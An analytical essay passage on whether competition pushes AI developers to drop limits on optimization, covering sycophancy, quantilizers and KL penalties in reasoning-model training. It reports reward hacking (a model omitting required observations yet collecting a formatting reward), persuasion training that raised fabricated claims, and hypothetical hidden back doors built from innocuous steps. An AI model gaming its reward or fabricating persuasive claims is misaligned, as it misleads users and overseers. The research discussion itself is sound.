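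In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it presented as warmer and offered with new personalities such as "Friendly" and "Quirky", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). In December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed work on AI agents and advertising to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" and to top LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers to the same prompt. Competition was pushing OpenAI to rely more on user ratings about seven months after they had helped produce a model it had to withdraw.

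The memo shows what executives wanted, though, but not how OpenAI trained its next model. The company did not simply return to GPT-4o, its most agreeable chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to retire the model in February 2026 despite protests from devoted users, who had saved it once before and disliked the extra guardrails in GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, so OpenAI risked little by retiring it. It also kept correcting annoyances that everyone could see, including some that might well keep people chatting. TechRadar describes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers.

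### Whether users want more flattery

If users always preferred the more flattering chatbot, competition would make sycophancy steadily worse. The best evidence against this comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with one prompted to be more sycophantic, and some used no chatbot.

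The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the two sides closer by 0.22 standard deviations, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how far apart people's choices were, so the extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit without making people more extreme than they would have been alone.

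Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann then tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy over time. They suggest that current models may already flatter users about as much as users want.

This is close to what the worked example predicts for customers who can judge a product, which is that competition moves developers to the point customers prefer and no further. The experiment provides less evidence about whether that point is good for everyone. Its conversations concerned single decisions, whereas the worst cases the Times found involved people who came back every day for weeks. An average over 1,500 people could also easily miss a serious harm that affects fewer than one in a thousand.

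It is also unclear how much sycophancy an optimization limit would prevent. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly during pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than during training on human preferences, which researchers have usually blamed. If so, a KL penalty that holds a model close to its fine-tuned version will preserve much of the sycophancy already there. Even so, the GPT-4o update shows that a badly chosen reward can increase sycophancy. The paper also points out that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement sycophancy brings, while users bear most of the risks.

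### What happens when models compete for an audience

The sceptics' argument is tested hardest when the audience cannot check what it is told. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, or posts about real news articles. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters with different biographies, then chose between pairs of messages. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

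The researchers measured success by how often the trained model beat its original version. They then had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content. The results for text feedback were as follows:

| Task | Model | Win rate above 50%, in points | Share of messages with false content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
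| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the original model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning its material, while the trained model wrote that the case was silicone, which was not in the product description. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts also increased for both models.

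Some of these increases are smaller than they sound. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 6.3% is a gain in head-to-head win rate, not in sales. The 14.0% is a relative increase in Llama's rate of misleading pitches, which rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more out of 1,024. The largest increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which nearly tripled, but Llama's fell by more than a quarter on the same task.

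The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and other demographics, the models again became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism in elections by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competing for approval therefore seems to make some kinds of dishonesty more common, depending on what the audience rewards. The experiment compares models only before and after training, so it cannot show whether a tighter limit would have kept most of the persuasiveness while avoiding most of the falsehoods.

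The researchers then tested whether the gains carried over to real people by showing them pairs of product descriptions, one written by the original Llama and one by the trained version. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to its success rate with the simulated audience. However, they only had to say which description would make them more likely to buy. Someone who bought the watch case would discover it wasn't silicone, and might return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users with outside knowledge may penalize fabricated claims.

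Sales is therefore the task where a market is most likely to correct the problem. Voters and social media users have far fewer opportunities to find out that they were misled. In one post about a bombing in Pakistan, the trained model wrote that 80 people had died, when its source article reported at least 78. A reader has almost no way to notice this error and, unlike a customer, has no product to return.

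Developers sometimes restrict such uses themselves. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's commercial service, OpenAI rejected the election task because it blocks training on election content. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract engagement.

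## How much performance a quantilizer gives up to an unlimited rival

The competitive objection starts from the premise that limiting optimization lowers performance. Simple arithmetic can be used to calculate how much performance a quantilizer gives up, which ranges from nothing to almost everything. We can isolate the effect of the limit by first assuming that the proxy is accurate, so that a higher score always means a better result. This assumption favours the unlimited rival because it removes the risk of over-optimization.

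### Three kinds of task

On a task that a system either passes or fails, such as proving a theorem, a quantilizer whose scorer never makes mistakes succeeds with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability that the base policy succeeds. The quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy's behaviour, and every success outscores every failure. If p is at least q, it picks only successes. If p is smaller, successes make up a fraction p/q of what it picks from. An unlimited rival succeeds every time, provided it can find a success at all.

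Suppose people steering a robot with a joystick make coffee half the time. A quantilizer built on their behaviour with q = 0.25 makes coffee every time, and the unlimited rival can do no better. Now suppose the base policy is random motor commands, and one random sequence in a trillion makes coffee. The same quantilizer then succeeds four times in a trillion.

On most tasks, success is a matter of degree. If the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the top fraction q averages φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff and φ(z) is the height of the standard curve there. At q = 0.01, this is about 2.7. A normal distribution has no highest score, so it is more useful to compare the quantilizer with a rival that has a looser limit. At q = one in a million, the rival averages about 4.9, so loosening the limit ten thousandfold less than doubles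 the distance above the mean.

Some tasks have much heavier tails, where a few results are worth more than all the others combined. These are usually modeled with a Pareto distribution. With a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, the probability of a score above x is 1/x². The cutoff for the top fraction q is then 1/√q, and scores above any cutoff average twice the cutoff, so the quantilizer averages 2/√q. The rival at q = one in a million therefore averages 100 times as much as the quantilizer at q = 0.01.

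| Quantile q | Pass rate if p = 0.001 | Normal scores, standard deviations above the mean | Pareto scores, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.7 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 3.4 | 63 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 4.9 | 2,000 |

How far a rival with a looser limit pulls ahead therefore depends mostly on the shape of the upper tail of the performance distribution. Translation and customer service probably have thin tails, since the best translation can only be so much better than a good one. Drug discovery and start-up investment probably have heavy tails, and a firm that kept a strict limit on optimization in those fields could fall too far behind to catch up.

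An accurate proxy is also hardest to believe in when scores have heavy tails. A very high score may come from a very good result or a very large error, and if the errors have heavier tails than the results, the highest scores will mostly be errors. Suppose that, in the Pareto example, the proxy misses harm that averages 0.1 under the base policy. The quantilizer's guaranteed true score is then 2/√q − 0.1/q, which peaks at 20 − 10 = 10 when q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 the average proxy score has tripled to 63, but the guarantee has fallen to −37. As q shrinks, the guarantee eventually turns negative for any distribution of scores with a finite average, because the upper bound on average harm grows in proportion to 1/q and the average score grows more slowly.

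### When a safe limit is also free

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a billion tasks, and the operator can tolerate one in a million. Since a quantilizer can make disasters up to 1/q times likelier, q has to be at least 0.001. On a pass-or-fail task, the limit costs nothing only if q is no greater than p. A limit that is both safe and free must therefore satisfy

(base policy's disaster rate) / (tolerable disaster rate) ≤ q ≤ p.

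With these numbers, such a q exists only if the base policy completes the task at least once in a thousand attempts. If it succeeds once in a hundred, any q between 0.001 and 0.01 works. If it succeeds once in a million, the safe quantilizer completes the task 0.1% of the time, while an unlimited rival completes it every time.

To succeed even half the time on that last task, a developer would need q = 0.000002. Its disaster ceiling would then be one in 2,000, or 500 times the tolerable rate. A limit loose enough to keep a developer competitive in a race may therefore be too loose to keep people safe. Developers in a race tend to be pursuing things that ordinary behaviour almost never achieves, such as a new weapon or a scientific breakthrough. In many commercial contests, however, firms compete on price and reliability at tasks their base policies already do well.

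The tolerable rate also falls as a product becomes more popular. If it performs a million tasks a year and its operator accepts a 1% chance of disaster over the year, the tolerable rate is one disaster in 100 million tasks, and q has to be at least 0.1.

These are worst cases. If disasters are no more common among high-scoring actions than among others, the quantilizer causes them no more often than the base policy does, whatever q is. But an operator who doesn't know which actions are harmful can't count on this. The base policy's disaster rate is also very hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a billion, the operator would need about three billion tasks without a disaster. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* thinks an unsafe base policy is a more important problem than the safety lost by filtering its outputs.

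An obvious remedy is to improve the base policy, since a higher p leaves more room for a safe limit. The post considers prompting a language model to write as a good and extremely capable person. But such a prompt is also a form of selection. If one in 10,000 of the writers the model can imitate fits the description, the prompt alone can make an output up to 10,000 times likelier. The post also warns that heavy sampling might turn up a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Another commenter suggests training the model on its own outputs so that its standard of good work gradually improves. If each round keeps only the top 10%, three rounds together can make an output up to 1,000 times likelier.

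### Small choices that add up

The same multiplication happens inside a single task. Suppose an agent works through a plan in 20 steps and at each step picks at random from the better half of what its base policy might do. No option at any step becomes more than twice as likely as under the base policy, but a particular sequence of 20 options can become 2²⁰ times likelier, or about a million times. To limit the increase for the whole plan to a factor of 1,000, the agent would need q = 0.71 at each step, which means discarding only the worst 29% of its options.

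Suppose each step adds an independent, normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1. The totals below are relative to the base policy's average.

| What the agent picks from | Ceiling for the whole plan | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Better half of complete plans | 2 | 3.6 |
| Better half of options at every step | About 1 million | 16 |
| Best millionth of complete plans | 1 million | 22 |

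For about the same ceiling, choosing among complete plans gives a better score than choosing step by step. But an agent would have to generate around a million complete plans to find one that good, whereas it can estimate the better half of its options at each step from a handful of samples. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to apply the limit step by step. It could truthfully advertise a quantile of 0.5 and still score more than four times as much as a rival that applied 0.5 to complete plans.

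The danger depends on the kind of harm. If each step does separate damage that adds up, picking from the better half at every step can at most double the expected total. The factor of a million applies when the harm comes from the steps in combination, for example when 20 ordinary-looking edits to a program together open a back door. A more outlandish example is a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, with both choices equally likely under its base policy. If another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the file, the trades could encode any program, though no single trade would look unusual.

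A quantilizer's KL divergence, measured in bits (yes-or-no choices) instead of nats, is log₂(1/q), which is 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 20 bits at q = one in a million. One objection to quantilizers, which builds on this, is that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output can be only n bits long.

The argument is that if the base policy generates strategies at random and favours short ones, a quantilizer that samples from the top 2⁻ⁿ of strategies matches an optimizer limited to n bits of output, up to a fixed number of extra bits. The best strategy that fits in n bits comes up about once in 2ⁿ draws, so everything in the top 2⁻ⁿ is at least about as good. Conversely, the optimizer can work from a fixed list of randomly generated strategies. One from the top 2⁻ⁿ will appear in roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to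 give its position. On this view, quantilizers fail as a safety measure because they amount to restricting an AI's output, which researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

The equivalence also looks bad for quantilizers' competitiveness. Twenty bits is very little compared with the couple of thousand in a page of English, all of which an unlimited rival can choose. With simple sampling, each extra bit also doubles the number of outputs the quantilizer must generate. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* replies that a developer might avoid repeating this sampling by training a second model on the filtered outputs.

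But the proof relies on a base policy of random strategies. If the base policy imitates people, a quantile of 0.25 applies two bits of selection to things a person might have done, and nearly all of the competence comes from the imitation. A developer that keeps its limit must therefore compete mainly by improving its base policy. If better training raises the base policy's success rate on some task from one in a million to one in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 goes from 0.1% success to 100% with no change to q. A rival that adopts the same base policy gains nothing more on that task by removing its limit.

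### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy and the true objective diverge. People played each task to provide demonstrations, and each quantilizer learned to imitate only those in the top fraction q by proxy score. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator that learned from all the demonstrations and with an RL agent that maximized the proxy.

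| Task | Proxy | True objective | Demonstrations | What the RL agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Keep going and cover distance | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

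On all three tasks, the RL agent got a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilizers beat it on the true objective. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

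The results also fit the theory poorly, since Carey expected quantilizers to do best on Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where they have a guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the mismatch. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations for Hopper but only nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. A company with millions of recorded examples would not have this problem. The paper is also inconsistent about which quantiles it covers. Its description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, which leaves out the one setting that clearly beat imitation.

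Carey's theorems set out when a quantilizer is the right choice at all. Let k be the average harm that the proxy misses under the base policy. If the proxy can also miss benefits, but none larger than c, the quantilizer's guaranteed true score is

(average proxy score) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

This is the best guarantee available in that case, but the last term reduces it substantially, by nine times c at q = 0.1 and 99 times c at q = 0.01.

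If instead the harm can never exceed some amount and the benefits are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation. Suppose the best available action scores 10, the base policy averages 6, and the hidden harm is at most 1 but averages 0.1 under the base policy. A maximizer then guarantees 9 and an imitator 5.9. The unlimited rival is the better choice on tasks like this, where the worst outcome is a minor nuisance.

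Quantilizers are therefore worth using only in a fairly narrow range of cases. Small improvements on human behaviour must be enough for the job, and the proxy score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. Whatever people care about must show up in either the proxy or the demonstrations, and rare hidden benefits must not matter much. Some valuable commercial tasks may well meet these conditions. But an AI that acts freely in the world could do enormous unforeseen good or harm, and only imitation keeps a guarantee in that setting.

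### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as mainly a theoretical tool. Recent experiments on language models have mostly used similar methods, especially variants of best-of-n sampling. They suggest that when the proxy is noisy, a fairly strict limit on optimization can improve true performance.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-n sampling with more than 16 draws made answers worse. Sixteen draws correspond to a quantile of about 0.06, so a developer with a proxy this noisy would gain nothing by optimizing harder than that.

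*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the prize most. The paper studies soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). Setting λ = 0 gives the base policy, and raising λ approaches ordinary best-of-n, so adjusting λ limits how strongly the method optimizes for the score.

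One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, generated by a small open model, Pythia-1.4B. The proxy was designed to be correct for 95% of the answers, but in the top 5% a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In the same set-up, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick only answers with corrupted proxy scores, while one with q = 0.5 would pick such an answer a tenth of the time.

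Khalaf and colleagues then trained proxy reward models on up to 80,000 preference pairs, with and without label errors. Where over-optimization appeared, tuning λ let the system reach the peak true score and stay there. But a developer needs a sample of true scores to find the right setting in advance, and it may not have one for the harms it most wants to avoid.

A limit can also be too strict. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions in models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Moderate settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain. A firm that chose the very soft setting out of caution would have a less capable robot that was no safer.

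Other researchers try to correct the proxy instead of limiting the strength of selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu et al., 2026) subtracts a penalty from an answer's score when the reward model seems uncertain about it, and reports that this substantially reduces over-optimization with little extra computation. It tests the method on mathematics and reasoning problems, where anyone can check the answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and weights them using a small set of verified answers. Its results keep improving with more samples and beat ordinary best-of-n. Methods like these make stronger optimization safer, which reduces the need for a limit and increases the performance a developer gives up by keeping one.

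Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest average reward any method could achieve for a given KL divergence. In their tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to this maximum, while two standard RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, scored well below it. A developer that fixes a KL budget can therefore get more reward from best-of-n than from RL, provided it has the extra compute.

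## What KL limits cost in language-model training, and who dropped them

The KL penalty provides the best record of how developers treat a limit on optimization. For several years it was a standard part of training on human preferences. In 2025 many developers turned to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and a good number of them dropped the penalty, which no law or agreement required them to keep. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether competition removes limits, but the developers changed the reward at the same time, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate.

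### From learned rewards to checkable answers

To train a language model on human preferences, developers first have people compare pairs of answers. They fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they add the KL penalty because the language model may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. They usually apply the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word), relative to a reference model, which is typically a frozen copy from before RL. If a token is twice as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.69β, where β is the penalty's weight.

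When a question has a known answer, developers can train without the reward model. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and awards 1 for a match and −1 for anything else. Because a program can parse a formula incorrectly, the team had a language model rewrite the mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys open attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Most of these attempts rewarded accuracy in a similar way, and usually also rewarded the model for putting its answer in a set format.

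Most of these projects used an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by how much the rewards vary. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four out of 16 are right, the right answers score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25 before any division. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. The original version of GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty.

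*DAPO* left out the KL penalty. It argues that training on preferences aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas a reasoning model "can diverge significantly from the initial model, thus this restriction is not necessary". This explains why the penalty gets in the way, but not why a developer can safely drop it. A better argument for safety is that *DAPO* also replaces reward models, which it notes are prone to reward hacking, with a check of the final answer.

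It is unclear how much DAPO gained by dropping the penalty. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, the team's plain version of GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Five successive changes raised the score to 50, but removing the penalty wasn't one of them. DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model, with a weak penalty and twice as many training steps.

DAPO also loosened GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can rise in a single update. GRPO normally stops pushing the probability up once it has risen by 20%, and DAPO raised this to 28% so that unlikely tokens could become more probable faster. Such a cap only slows the model's drift, since a token that starts at 1% and gains 20% at every update reaches about 95% after 25 updates. Without the KL penalty, nothing in DAPO's objective refers to the starting model.

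### Who kept the penalty and who dropped it

Several other developers also dropped the penalty, as DAPO did. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He et al., 2025) set it to zero after finding that it pulled the model back towards the reference model in later training and hindered its progress. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) dropped it because the model drifted a long way regardless and running a copy of the reference model was not worth the computation. The copy has to process every token the new model generates, and for a model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, it takes up 64 gigabytes of memory. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped the penalty to allow freer updates and reported that this did not lead to over-optimization.

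In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept the penalty for a very long training run but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent version of the model in training. DeepSeek has also kept a penalty in some form. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes one in the training objective, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run that gave the penalty a very small weight and regularly replaced the reference model. By *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company was setting the penalty's strength separately for each kind of task.

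| Report | Date | What the developer did with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | December 2024 | Kept it |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, run on Qwen-32B | January 2025 | Kept it at β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Dropped it |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1* | May 2025 | Dropped it |
| *ProRL* | May 2025 | Kept it and periodically replaced the reference model |
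| *Magistral* | June 2025 | Dropped it |
| *Olmo 3* | November 2025 | Dropped it |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Kept a corrected version, with a strength that varies by domain |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results in fields such as mathematics. It also says the usual way of estimating KL divergence in GRPO was faulty. The old formula, which appears in the V3 report, is r − ln r − 1, where r is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. If a token has become a thousand times less likely than it was under the reference model, the formula raises its probability with a weight of 999. Such large corrections add noise, lower the quality of the model's answers and can make training unstable. Some of the problems that developers blamed on KL limits may therefore have come from the faulty estimate.

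Some teams have added or tightened a KL constraint partway through training. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MM-Eureka project trained its model without a KL constraint and then added one in a second stage, while OThink-MR1 gradually tightened its constraint.

The developers in the table all publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose the KL settings for their leading models, and *DAPO* says that OpenAI's account of o1, its first reasoning model, concealed key details of training. The table therefore gives little evidence about the companies under the most commercial pressure.

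### What the penalty costs in controlled comparisons

A few research teams have trained the same model with and without the KL penalty and changed nothing else. The table shows the resulting models' scores out of 100 on math tests.

| Study | Model | Before RL | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward* | Qwen3-1.7B | 41.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
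| Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT* | Qwen2.5-3B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.8 | 60.5 | 64.1 |

Han and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the KL penalty, averaged over five sets of problems from primary school to competition level. For ordinary GRPO, the difference was only 0.6 points. They also tested two versions with an extra reward for concise answers. Removing the penalty raised accuracy by 0.2 points in one and lowered it by 0.8 in the other. The average effect across the three methods was practically zero, and differences this small could easily be noise.

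The KL penalty reduced improvement much more in experiments by Li and colleagues, who let each model make four attempts at every problem in MATH, a standard test. Across three training algorithms and two model sizes, models trained with the penalty improved 46% to 64% as much as models trained without it. A developer competing on mathematics scores would find that loss hard to accept.

However, dropping the penalty damaged other abilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, the 3B model scored 48.9 before RL, 48.0 after GRPO with the penalty and 35.0 after GRPO without it. The model also got worse at recognizing questions that have no answer, and its calibration worsened. Li and colleagues took ten answers to each question and treated the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy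 was 10 percentage points before RL, 12.5 after training with the penalty and 21 after training without it.

To find out why, the researchers trained some models only on right answers and others only on wrong ones. GRPO rewards every token in a right answer, including any faulty steps along the way, which makes the model overconfident. It also penalizes every token in a wrong answer, including good grammar and true statements, so the model loses knowledge it had before. Training only on wrong answers lowered the MATH score from 41 to 29 without the KL penalty, but only to 40 with it.

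Hong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, it learned faster and reached a higher score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures. Later its score began to fall, while the penalized model's score kept rising slowly. The unpenalized model also fluctuated more and did worse on general tests that weren't about reasoning.

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained small models to answer questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, but a weight of just 0.0001 prevented this, which the researchers think may be due to the nature of the task. The small penalty did not stop the model from gaming its reward. When they asked it to write down what it observed before answering, it sometimes left the observation out and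 still collected the reward for correct formatting. When they added a reward for length, the model added more formatting tags with no useful reasoning in them.

### Why the results differ

One obvious difference is the penalty weight. Han and colleagues used β = 0.001, while Li and colleagues used 0.04, which is 40 times stronger. But in principle, even 0.04 should be too weak to stop a model from learning to answer correctly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The smallest change, in KL terms, that would make it always right is to stop giving the wrong answers and keep the relative odds of the right ones the same, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a perfect scorer would. The KL divergence is then 4.6 nats, so the penalty is 0.18 at β = 0.04 and less than 0.005 at β = 0.001, both far smaller than the reward.

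RL uses KL less efficiently, because it also changes a model's phrasing, layout and habits in ways that don't increase reward. If these changes average 0.01 nats per token, they total 50 nats over a 5,000-token answer. The penalty for them is then 0.05 at β = 0.001, but 2 at β = 0.04, which is twice the reward for a right answer. This estimate ignores GRPO's reward rescaling, but it fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n. It also suggests that much of the penalty comes from changes that don't increase reward, so a developer whose training method made fewer of them would have less to gain from dropping the penalty.

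The length of training matters too. A researcher who stopped Hong and colleagues' experiment early would have seen only the benefits of removing the penalty. The choice of tests also matters. Han and colleagues' comparison covers only mathematics, so it cannot detect a loss of factual accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why such losses are likely. At β = 0 the training objective depends only on the reward, not on the base model, so nothing in it discourages the model from forgetting whatever the reward doesn't test.

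Researchers also use "KL penalty" to mean different things. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed on tasks where the reward came only at the very end. That penalty measured divergence from the version of the model that had produced the latest batch of answers, so it restrained each update but didn't limit how far the model could eventually move from its base policy. The result is good evidence that penalties help to stabilize training, but it doesn't show whether the benefits of an optimization limit outweigh its drawbacks.

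Whether a model can be trained without a KL penalty depends heavily on its reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used no KL penalty when training a small model to write programs. When the reward came from running the programs against tests, the model improved steadily and its answers stayed at around 5,300 tokens after 100 steps. Four rewards based on the model's own confidence also raised performance at first, but the model then learned that short answers made it more confident. Its answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer, and it lost much of its ability to reason. This over-optimization of a poor proxy took fewer than 100 steps.

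### A penalty that can be combined with high scores

Two of the teams that measured how much the penalty hurt performance also redesigned it. Hong and colleagues weakened it for right answers to hard questions. If only one of the model's eight attempts at a question is right, that answer gets 29% of the usual penalty, and if four are right, each gets 74%. Wrong answers get the full penalty. The model scored 66.1 on MathVista with this design and 64.1 without any penalty, so on this test a well-designed limit was better than none.

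Li and colleagues penalized the model's divergence from a mixture of 80% itself and 20% the reference model. Their 3B model scored 60.0 on MATH, almost as high as without a penalty, and 46.5 on TruthfulQA, almost as high as with the ordinary penalty. But because the mixture is 80% the model itself, no token can be more than 1.25 times as likely under the model as under the mixture. The measured divergence therefore never exceeds ln 1.25, or 0.22 nats per token, even if the model does something the reference model would never do.

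Both designs reduce the penalty for adopting successful behaviour that used to be rare. This is helpful when the success is genuine, but less so when the model has found a way to fool the checker, which will also look like a rare success on a hard question. The redesigned penalties may protect a model's general knowledge well while offering little protection against the kind of behaviour that an optimization limit is supposed to prevent.

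### Replacing the reference model

A developer can also keep the penalty and its weight unchanged but let the model drift without limit by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps in the run on Qwen-32B. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes penalizing divergence from a changing reference model as standard practice.

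Each full round of training under the penalty multiplies an output's probability by e^(score/β), before rescaling. If the developer then makes the result the new reference model and starts again, the next round multiplies by the same factor. After k rounds the total factor is

e^(k·score/β),

which is what a single round would have produced with a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at 0.04 therefore end up in the same place as one round at 0.004.

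Suppose one in a thousand of the base policy's outputs earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 1. With a fixed reference model, training raises the probability of a rewarded output to at most 0.27%. If the developer instead replaces the reference model with the newly trained model after every round, the probability reaches 52% after seven rounds, even though β never changes. By then the model is 2.9 nats from the original base policy, compared with 0.001 nats after the first round.

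Developers have legitimate reasons to replace the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, in training on preferences, this worked better than a fixed penalty. It also worked better than keeping the original reference model and weakening β to β/2, β/3 and so on, which should in theory lead to the same policy. The paper attributes the advantage to each new reference model holding the policy close to a region where the reward model is accurate. In a test with a small model that wrote summaries, longer intervals between replacements gave a better balance between true performance and KL divergence. Careful replacement can therefore reduce over-optimization by steering the policy's drift, but it removes any fixed bound on how far the model ends up from behaviour that people trust.

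### How much of the gain the base model could already reach

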